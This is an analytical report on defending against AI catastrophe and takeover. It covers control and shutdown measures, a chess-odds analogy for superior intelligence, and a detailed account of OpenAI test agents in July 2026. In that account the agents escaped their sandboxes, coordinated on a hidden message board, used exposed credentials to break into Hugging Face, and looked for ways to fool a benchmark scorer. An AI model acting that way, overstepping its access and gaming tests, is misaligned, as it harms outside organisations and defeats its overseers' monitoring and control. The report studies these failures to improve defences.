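# Defending against AI catastrophe when the route of attack cannot be foreseen

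## The problem and the kinds of defence

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Some people who study it expect future systems to be more capable than the humans guarding against them, which makes defence hard to plan. Defenders have to commit resources before an attack, based on the dangers they can think of, and a cleverer attacker can then study what they have built before choosing its method.

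In this report, a *route* is a means by which an AI could cause a catastrophe. The usual lists of routes are fairly short. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) covers nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI agents seizing the internet. These agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might then break into power grids, water systems and banks. Persuading officials is another possible route.

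The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines an AI as *misaligned* if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Alignment* means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. *Control* means limiting and watching an AI so that it cannot do serious harm even if alignment has failed.

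*Superintelligence* means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. An AI that only equalled humans at those tasks would count as artificial general intelligence under Bengio and colleagues' definition, though newspapers often treat the two terms as synonyms. The difference between equalling humans and far exceeding them matters a great deal to a defender.

Bengio and colleagues define *loss of control* as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find this implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. *Takeover* is the form of loss of control in which AI systems hold decisive power and people can no longer stop them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on the difference between "extremely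 costly" and "impossible", because a response plan is useful only while people can still regain control. If they could not, the useful work has to be done beforehand. The paper also separates accidents, such as a swarm of agents that drains a financial market before anyone can intervene, from adversarial cases, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it. Unlike an accident, an adversary may switch to another route when one is closed, which is called *substitution*.

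### Three kinds of defence

*Root-cause defence* keeps a capable AI from existing or from trying to do harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require an AI with the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Restraint in building AI addresses the capabilities, alignment addresses the propensity, and control mostly addresses the opportunity. For example, under the rule of least privilege in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, an AI gets only the permissions its task requires, so an assistant that books travel cannot also run code on the company's servers.

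Whoever sets those permissions doesn't need to understand viruses or power grids, but does need to know which AI is dangerous before it acts. This is getting harder because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, according to Bengio and colleagues. Every developer able to build such a system also has to apply the measure, since one company's permissions don't restrict a competitor's AI.

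*Hardening* makes a known route harder to use. For example, firms that synthesise DNA can screen each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). The defender must know in advance that the attack will be biological, that someone will have to order DNA for it, and which sequences to flag. Attempts to measure a society's preparedness depend on similar foresight. Under the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), an assessor chooses what to measure based on forecast shocks and hypothetical chains of causes leading to them.

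*Route-independent defence* is separate from the AI's own design and should work whatever route the AI takes. The standard example is an emergency shutdown of computing. Gruetzemacher's version targets data centres, networks, robots, factories and the power supply, all of which, he argues, an AI operating at global scale needs to keep running. In his view, defenders do not have to outsmart a superintelligence if they build on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around.

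A defender who relies on a shutdown does not need to know the route of attack, but must know where the AI is running and detect the problem in time to act. Gruetzemacher puts detection outside his scope and acknowledges that some incidents could move faster than human decisions. Switching off computers also does not stop a biological virus that is already circulating, so a shutdown can work whatever the route only while the attack still depends on the computers.

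### Who or what is attacking

Discussions of the pathogen route often mix up different attackers. In a 2025 report, RAND, a US research institute, described how novel pathogens from a laboratory might infect large populations in several places. In that scenario, the Los Angeles Times notes, people oversee and carry out the attack. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, instead describes an out-of-control AI that uses robots to make and spread the pathogens, in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. The defender's position is very different in the two accounts, even though the route is the same.

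A *person misusing an AI* has human motives, can be arrested, and often relies on the AI to make up for limited skill. A *misaligned AI near human level* has no body to arrest and may run as many copies at once, but it makes mistakes that a good human expert could notice. A *superintelligence* would be better than its watchers at nearly everything, including evasion. Mixed cases are possible, since a person could instruct an AI to undermine human control.

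Screening DNA orders helps a good deal against human attackers. Someone who needs an AI's help to plan an attack may have no other way to get the material, and a suspicious order could alert the authorities. Screening also makes an attack harder for a misaligned AI near human level, because the AI has to recruit or deceive someone with a laboratory and could make a mistake at each extra step. A superintelligence might design a sequence that resembles nothing on the screeners' list, or use a route other than biology. Screening would then delay the attack at best, and nobody can say beforehand for how long.

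The value of alignment depends on the threat. An AI that does what its user intends would also help a terrorist, so to prevent misuse developers have to train their models to refuse harmful requests. Those refusals are fragile in open-weight models, because anyone can download the models and retrain them to remove the protections. Against a superintelligence, alignment and restraint have a great advantage because they don't require anyone to outmatch it. But Bengio and colleagues still call alignment an open scientific problem.

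An emergency shutdown would not stop a person who already has the pathogen in a freezer, but it could be very effective against an AI confined to one known data centre. Whether it would stop a superintelligence depends on whether the operators act before copies have spread, and a superintelligence would presumably anticipate a shutdown.

Russell told AFP that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk for the next year or two. That is a decent reason to pay for hardening now, but a weak one for believing that the same spending protects against a superintelligence. Part of the literature on preparedness is plainly about human attackers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, for instance, recommends devising ways to hinder malicious actors from turning frontier AI into a weapon.

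### What the defender does not know

A defender can be ignorant of the route of attack in two ways. In the first, the defender has a complete list of routes but does not know which one the attacker will use. Someone guarding a building with five doors, for example, can lock every door, or put the best locks on the most likely ones, and can at least estimate what remains exposed. In the second, the attacker's route is not on the list at all. However the defender divides the budget among the listed routes, none of it will protect against the attack, except by luck.

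Suppose an attacker has the same chance of success on each of five listed routes, and the defender halves that chance on every one. If the list is complete, the total risk halves, and the attacker gains nothing by switching routes. Now suppose there is an even chance that the attack comes by a sixth, unlisted route, where the attacker still has the original chance of success. The total risk then falls by only a quarter. If the attacker knows about the sixth route and can see the defences on the other five, it will take the sixth, and the risk will not fall at all.

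In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans could make them extinct, because they cannot begin to comprehend nuclear weapons. The comparison makes it plausible that a human list of routes has gaps, but it gives no estimate of how much of the danger lies in them. Nobody can give an example of a route that nobody has thought of, because naming a route puts it on the list. This applies to Russell's own example of lethal action beyond our understanding, the removal of oxygen from the atmosphere, even if nobody knows how an AI would do it.

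Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over its conduct, admitted on X that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. Critics see this vagueness as a fault in the argument. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and calls them science fiction. He has a point, because a warning without a scenario gives critics little to test. One reply is that a warning can be sound without a scenario, just as a chess spectator can know who will win without knowing how.

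### Resilience by function

Some measures are about a society's ability to take a blow. By *resilience* Bengio and colleagues mean how well a society can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards, and they sort measures by those four functions. Their examples for cyber attacks are the easiest to picture:

| Function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs | Multi-factor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity besides the password |
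| Absorb | Keeps critical functions going during the shock | Dividing a network so that operators can isolate infected systems while backup equipment carries on |
| Recover | Restores normal function afterwards | Rebuilding systems from backups that the operator keeps offline |
| Adapt | Changes the system so that it is less vulnerable next time | Reporting incidents to a qualified body that can pass on the lessons |

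Resistance is mostly hardening, which requires knowing the route of attack. Absorption and recovery can require less foresight. A food reserve feeds people after a pandemic or a grid failure, and also after a government has cut the power to stop an AI. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they expect the harm from it to be manageable. But recovery and adaptation depend on people still being in charge afterwards. Reserves and backups are therefore a good defence against many catastrophes, including some that nobody foresaw, but a poor one against an AI takeover, after which there may be nobody in a position to restore the backups.

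Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work in an AI context, and they draw their examples from risks that did not involve AI. They add that judging any measure requires analysing the foreseen harm and how it might come about, which means the defender again needs a list of foreseen threats.

### AI capability in late 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because AI agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Some of that assessment is now out of date. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the November evidence suggests fast progress in AI research.

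METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control of the process. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

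OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of tasks in the company's own research that its agents completed alone. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The results vary a lot with the type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

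AI models' judgment lags behind their performance on verifiable tasks. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the popular forecasts imply, with the gap widening every month. His argument bears on how soon a superintelligence might arrive, but is less reassuring about misaligned systems nearer human level. An OpenAI researcher claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models, calls it "pretty misaligned" in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*,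 because it pursues what an automated grader would reward and drifts from what the user asked for. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, sixteen months after these reports.

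## Chess engines: knowing who will win without knowing how

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has compared AI with strong chess players since at least 2008. In two blog posts from that October, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagined Garry Kasparov playing a much weaker opponent. A spectator who could always predict Kasparov's next move would have to be as good at chess as Kasparov. Ordinary spectators can't do that, but they can still be confident that he will win. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the next turn, but he expects to arrive at the airport.

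Kasparov's moves are unpredictable to the spectator, but they aren't random. Suppose the spectator gives a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and someone replaces Kasparov with dice weighted by those probabilities. The dice would be just as hard to predict, but they would lose. So the spectator's confidence in Kasparov comes from knowing what he is trying to do and how good he is at it, not from guesses about his moves.

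Yudkowsky later named this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write realistic characters much more intelligent than himself. The further an agent's ability exceeds the observer's, the less the observer can predict its next action and the better the observer can predict the outcome. Predicting the outcome requires knowing the agent's goal, which everybody knows in chess. If an AI's goal is unclear, an observer can predict only that the AI will achieve it.

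Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, as an example in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they also address how someone can know the result of a game without knowing the moves that determine it, even though the rules of chess are fully known. They argue that knowing the rules is different from knowing all their consequences, which are too many for any person or chess engine to work out. A surprising move by a stronger player reveals a consequence that the weaker player had missed. By the same reasoning, an AI could surprise people without breaking any law of physics that they know.

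### From unpredictable moves to a strategy

In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to hardening. They grant that screening DNA orders and seriously repairing the internet's security would make the world a little safer from a rogue superintelligence. But they argue that a laboratory in another country might fill a suspicious order for a high enough price, and that a sufficiently smart AI might get around the screening. They also think that an AI smart enough to close every gap a superintelligence could find on the internet would almost surely be dangerous itself.

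Even if both efforts succeeded, they expect a superintelligence to use some other channel. It might found a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory, but they think it would most likely find something nobody can anticipate. They call hardening the world against the foreseeable routes the hardest thing humanity would ever have done, and say it "almost surely wouldn't work". The realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is therefore before anyone creates it. Many who call for a slowdown share this conclusion.

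Written out as premises, the argument looks roughly like this:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence, which is as much better than people at steering events as Stockfish is at steering a chess game.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival or human control.
3. People cannot list all the routes open to it.
4. Any channel through which it can affect the world for good is also a channel for harm, so nobody can close every channel and still get any use out of it.
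5. After people have closed the routes on their list, at least one route remains that is enough for a catastrophe, and the AI can find it and finish using it before anyone stops it.

If all five are true, hardening fails and people have to act earlier.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about machines that don't exist yet. Premise 3 is partly a matter of logic, since people who could foresee all of a superintelligence's best moves would be as good at planning as it is. But how much their list leaves out depends on the world. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult can draw against any intelligence because the game is too small for extra intelligence to matter. Premise 4 is close to true by definition, though it doesn't specify how much harm can be done through a given channel or how quickly. Premise 5 is empirical, and the argument depends on it most. Yudkowsky and Soares support it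 mainly with the general point about superior intelligence.

### Chess with missing pieces

Stockfish's victory is easy to predict partly because both players start with the same pieces. People would start with more than an AI, because they own the power stations and the armies and would at first control the computers it runs on. Chess games played at *odds*, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, roughly test how far superior skill makes up for inferior resources. An engine that gives "rook odds", for example, starts without a rook.

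Chess ratings measure the skill. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

which comes to 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.99 for a lead of 800. International masters are typically rated around 2400, and grandmasters, who hold the highest title, usually 2500 or more. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3700, over 800 points above the human record of 2882.

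In an informal trial, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 played Stockfish 14 with various pieces removed from the engine's side. With the queen missing, the amateur won nine games out of ten by avoiding bad blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity, until the extra queen decided the game. With two bishops missing, the amateur won about half the games. With a rook missing, the first win took about fifty attempts. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time.

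So a person of modest ability can beat a superhuman player, given a big enough lead in material. But Stockfish is badly suited to playing from behind, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. Once it is down a queen, every move loses against perfect play, so this method gives it little basis for choosing between them. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the problem through rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random with equal probability can't be exploited but also can't profit from the opponent's habits. Against humans, an engine that is far behind should choose moves that humans tend to answer wrongly, even if a perfect opponent would refute them.

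In November 2020 Dragon, a version of the engine Komodo, beat the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after giving him two pawns. According to Copeland, in *Nakamura To Play New 'Dragon' Engine In Odds Match*, Nakamura had Black in all eight games and stood to earn $250 for each win. He won none. On a computer chess forum, one member then suggested an engine that would deliberately play inferior moves that left its opponent with very few good replies, and claimed that it would easily beat the best human at rook odds. Another member, Uri Blass, objected, "Rook is a rook." The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, found the idea interesting but agreed with Blass. In *Dragon versus Nakamura*, Kaufman (2020) predicted that no engine would ever beat a top player in a series of rapid games at rook odds.

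Volunteers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine, specifically for odds play. An early version lost a match to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. By that November, a network trained for knight odds had beaten the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) reports that Nakamura planned to play it three times in May 2025, then kept going in the hope of a second win but never got one. He next tried rook odds and was surprised to lose again, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025).

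The later trials were more formal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event with prize money and anti-cheating measures, where the humans had 90 minutes each and Leela moved at blitz speed. In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over thirty consecutive blitz games. Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won the prize, and he had a losing record on his first day.

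| When | Engine | Missing at the start | Time per player | Human side | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Komodo's Dragon | Two pawns | Rapid | Hikaru Nakamura | 6.5–1.5 |
| Before November 2024 | Komodo | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | Grandmasters, in three matches | 7–14 |
| By November 2024 | Leela | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15–3 |
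| January 2025 | Leela | Knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 |
| May 2025 | Leela | Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Leela | Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Leela | Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Leela | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

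A large enough material advantage can still overcome a stronger player. Kaufman, who wrote up the Jerusalem event for Leela Chess Zero, estimates that at classical speed Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 if it started without a knight. The best grandmasters are rated higher than 2400, so they should win with an extra rook and time to think.

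But the same handicap protects humans much less than it used to. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points and a queen nine pawns, an engine rated 3500 should play like a 1700-rated club player when it starts without its queen. Kaufman wrote in December 2025 that a human needed nearly the strength of an international master to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz, and that Leela was beating grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games at rook odds. His 2020 prediction was about top players, so this doesn't refute it, but I doubt many people would bet on it now. Leela was already far better than any human without a handicap, and most of the change came from preparing it for games in which it starts behind.

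Humans also do much better against engines when they have more time. Joel Benjamin, playing with an extra knight, narrowly beat Leela at classical speed in January 2025. A day later Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5 to 0.5 in blitz at the same odds. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, found an international master who had lost 169 of his last 177 games at knight odds, most of them blitz. Kaufman estimates the difference between blitz and classical speed at about 600 rating points for strong humans playing at rook odds. Even with the longer time, nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

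This weakens the claim that the winner is easy to predict. That is true when the sides start equal and thousands of games have been played. When resources were unequal, a professional engine builder badly underestimated what engines could do. People who rely on humanity's lead in resources therefore have no good estimate of how large a lead is enough. But if the outcome is that hard to predict, Yudkowsky and Soares can't use chess to justify "almost surely" either.

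### How the weaker player wins

Humans who beat the engines at odds did so without foreseeing their moves. Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games. According to Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about engines, Navara settled on five principles: keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep positions simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch his clock. David Smerdon, another grandmaster, beat Komodo at knight odds. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, he recalls that a locked pawn structure in the last game removed the tactics, which left Komodo no chance to use its strengths.

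These methods reduce what the opponent can do with any move, so they don't depend on guessing the next one. Exchanging queens removes a whole class of attacks, including ones the human would never have foreseen. The AI equivalent is closer to limiting an AI's access to money, machines and people than to screening DNA orders. The chess example suggests, but can't prove, that defenders gain more from reducing the attacker's means in general than from guarding against a few lines of attack.

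In a *fortress*, the weaker side is so well blocked off that the stronger side can't make progress, whatever it plays. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows one that a beginner would recognise as a draw. White has extra pieces that can't do anything, and Black only has to keep moving the king, yet Stockfish rates White as winning. The page's conclusion is that an AI could have such blind spots and still defeat humanity, just as Stockfish still defeats every human. That seems right, because a blind spot helps the weaker side only if that side can steer the game into it.

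Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a forum member, played fourteen blitz games against Leela, which started each game a rook down. He drew five and lost nine. In the games he posted, he drew by closing the position and shuffling his king back and forth. The method is unreliable, but a defender who has a fortress, meaning a position the opponent cannot break through, doesn't need to know the attacker's plan. RAND's proposal for safeguards that rest on physical and mathematical limits has the same appeal.

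The engines have also become better at preventing simple positions. Leela's odds versions avoid exchanges where they can because, as Kaufman puts it, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. Exchanging everything was enough for an amateur against Stockfish. Against an engine that has learned to refuse exchanges, a player with a good policy still has to get through a long game. In the queen-for-knight challenge, humans needed more than 70 moves on average to win.

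### Where the comparison breaks down

A chess engine has all the rules and the position of every piece. In the match with Benjamin, Leela could examine up to 30,000 positions in about a second and a half, and each one was an exact forecast of what the moves would produce. An AI planning a catastrophe would have no such forecasts, because it couldn't work out by thought alone how a new virus spreads between people, which officials take bribes, or what the security services already know about it.

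The main general objection to arguments from superior intelligence is that, past some point, a planner needs more information rather than more thought, and information about the physical world arrives slowly. Cells take time to grow, and factories take months to build. Some systems also magnify small measurement errors, so a vastly better forecaster would probably still do badly at predicting the weather on a particular day next year. Each experiment or purchase takes time and gives people another chance to notice the plan.

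The objection works best against stories in which an AI invents a new weapon overnight, and less well against routes that need little new physical knowledge. An AI can test a software attack on its own copy of the program, and someone it is trying to persuade answers at once. It may also not need a long forecast, because it can correct its plan as it goes. An AI could also wait until people had given it the laboratories. The players in Jerusalem could use their extra time because they could see every move, but delay helps people much less if they don't know that an AI is working against them.

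Another difference, which favours the defender, is that a takeover is harder to practise than chess. By December 2025 the Leela odds bots had played over a million games on Lichess. Losing a game had no lasting consequences, and the people running the bots could keep adjusting the networks and the search. Kaufman reported in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that one new network gained about fifty rating points in tests against other bots. An AI attempting a takeover would get very few real attempts, and one failure might get it shut down. It could still practise some of the skills involved, because persuading people and writing software are also ordinary work for an AI.

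An AI attacking in the real world would have advantages that no chess player has. Leela can't buy back its queen or recruit enemy pieces, but an AI could earn money, copy itself and recruit people, so its initial disadvantage in resources might not last. The defenders would also have no complete list of possible moves, as chess players do. And unlike a single player trying to win, governments and companies would have to agree that they were under attack, and some of them might prefer to keep using the AI.

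All of this bears on premise 5. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that closing the obvious routes would not stop a superintelligence that was free to act for years. But the alternatives they name are slower than ordering DNA. A new religion needs time to gather followers, and a secret laboratory run by robots needs robots, a building and a power supply, all of which leave traces. Closing the quick routes could therefore delay an attack. However, Yudkowsky and Soares think the attack would most likely come by an unforeseen route, which could be just as quick.

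## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running on its own computers. The agents were skilled hackers, but they made many mistakes, unlike the opponent in the chess argument. But OpenAI later published a long technical report and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning, so it is possible to check what a defender had foreseen and what helped when foresight failed.

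OpenAI ran the test to measure how well its models could attack software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and an internal-only research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a known flaw in a program to turn into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a *flag*. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed environment without direct internet access, though it could fetch software from a server inside OpenAI. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to see the models' full ability.

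Many of the tasks were impossible, which nobody had intended. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

### What the agents did

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a note on the software server, where other agents could see it even though they were all supposed to be isolated from one another. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one of them reasoned on finding it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

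The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next morning it got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 eventually took part. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

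Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were looking for records of other runs stored at Hugging Face, which they hoped would show them how to fool the test's automated scorer. Early press reports, such as Fortune (2026), had assumed that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their flags and received full marks.

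OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions, so the agents' motive isn't entirely settled. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and acknowledge that it could have misled them. Still, the worry about the scorer appears both in the agents' private reasoning and in their messages to one another, so it is unlikely to be a single misreading.

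### What OpenAI had foreseen

The general kind of event was unsurprising. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that AIs had for years been finding odd ways to cheat on benchmarks and had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans. A decade earlier, OpenAI had written about models gaming their scores. It had also built the sandbox partly to prevent unauthorised outside connections, so it had clearly considered that agents might attempt them.

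The specific target was much harder to foresee. A planner would have had to guess that the agents would misunderstand how OpenAI marked the test and then look for the marking scheme at another company. Unlike a strong chess engine, these agents were hard to predict partly because they were mistaken about the test. A list of attack routes can therefore have gaps even when the attacker is no cleverer than the defender, especially if the defender assumes the attacker will act sensibly.

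But OpenAI's own records already showed many elements of the break-in. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on the software server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. One agent used an exposed login to look for the same file on Hugging Face. By 26 May agents had got onto the internet and were using other people's logins to create a repository there. So agents had used the server as a message board and escaped onto the internet at least six weeks before the break-in, and had already searched the eventual target.

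An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. Someone who had seen all the records could have predicted a good part of what followed without much imagination, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

### Who noticed, and when

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The main chances to stop the agents or identify them were these:

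| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still did not grasp the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network, and staff traced them to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
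| 5 July | The software server had crashed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that agents had administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the known holes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its systems | It cut off access, and published a disclosure on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the break-in to its own agents the next day |

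Hugging Face caught the attack first. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could tell an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, and that it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but that it couldn't identify which model was responsible. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

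On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own role only because of the 19 July alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. While investigating that attack, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in and had found the same account in its own investigation. By then, nine days had passed since the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and twelve since they first reached the internet from the rebuilt server.

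### Which defences worked

Closing the known holes delayed the agents by only about two days. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and the first attempts to reach the internet through it failed. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got out another way, and that afternoon they had a new message board. This is substitution, although no single attacker planned it. Tens of thousands of agents were running, many of them looking for a way around the same obstacles, and any agent that found one could tell the rest. Some came from a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, so they may have learned to share their findings there.

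Hugging Face's ordinary restrictions also held the agents up for much of 10 July. The site rejected some as bots, and others asked for access to private datasets and got no reply. One agent then found a way around these obstacles.

General monitoring did better than hardening. It flagged the agents' unusual activity on 27 June and again on 19 July, although no one had foreseen an attack on Hugging Face. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, early enough to prevent it, but the people who received it let the run continue. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

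OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In other tests after the incident, it found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, after it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction might leave a few agents among tens of thousands that would still attempt a break-in, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

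Hugging Face's public disclosure also worked, though only after the damage was done. Because of it and the company's good records, Hugging Face and OpenAI could match their evidence within a day of OpenAI's last alert. Hugging Face used an open-weight AI to help work out what had happened, and Astral Codex Ten suggests this could be called a victory for AI in cybersecurity.

Most of the attack ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, and none of these defences explains why. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

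OpenAI then had trouble finding everything it needed to switch off, even though it was searching its own computers for its own model and there was no sign that the model was trying to hide. It reported that it had shut down the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

### Similar incidents in 2026

Similar incidents occurred at other developers and elsewhere at OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. On 20 July, a day before it publicly admitted the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of another unreleased model, which had escaped its sandbox and submitted code to a public software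 project.

In several of these cases the agents were trying to finish a task or get a better score, and used other people's systems to do it. The barriers around them were also weaker than the developers had assumed. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents improvised message boards too, and cite a report from the UK AI Security Institute about its own cyber tests.

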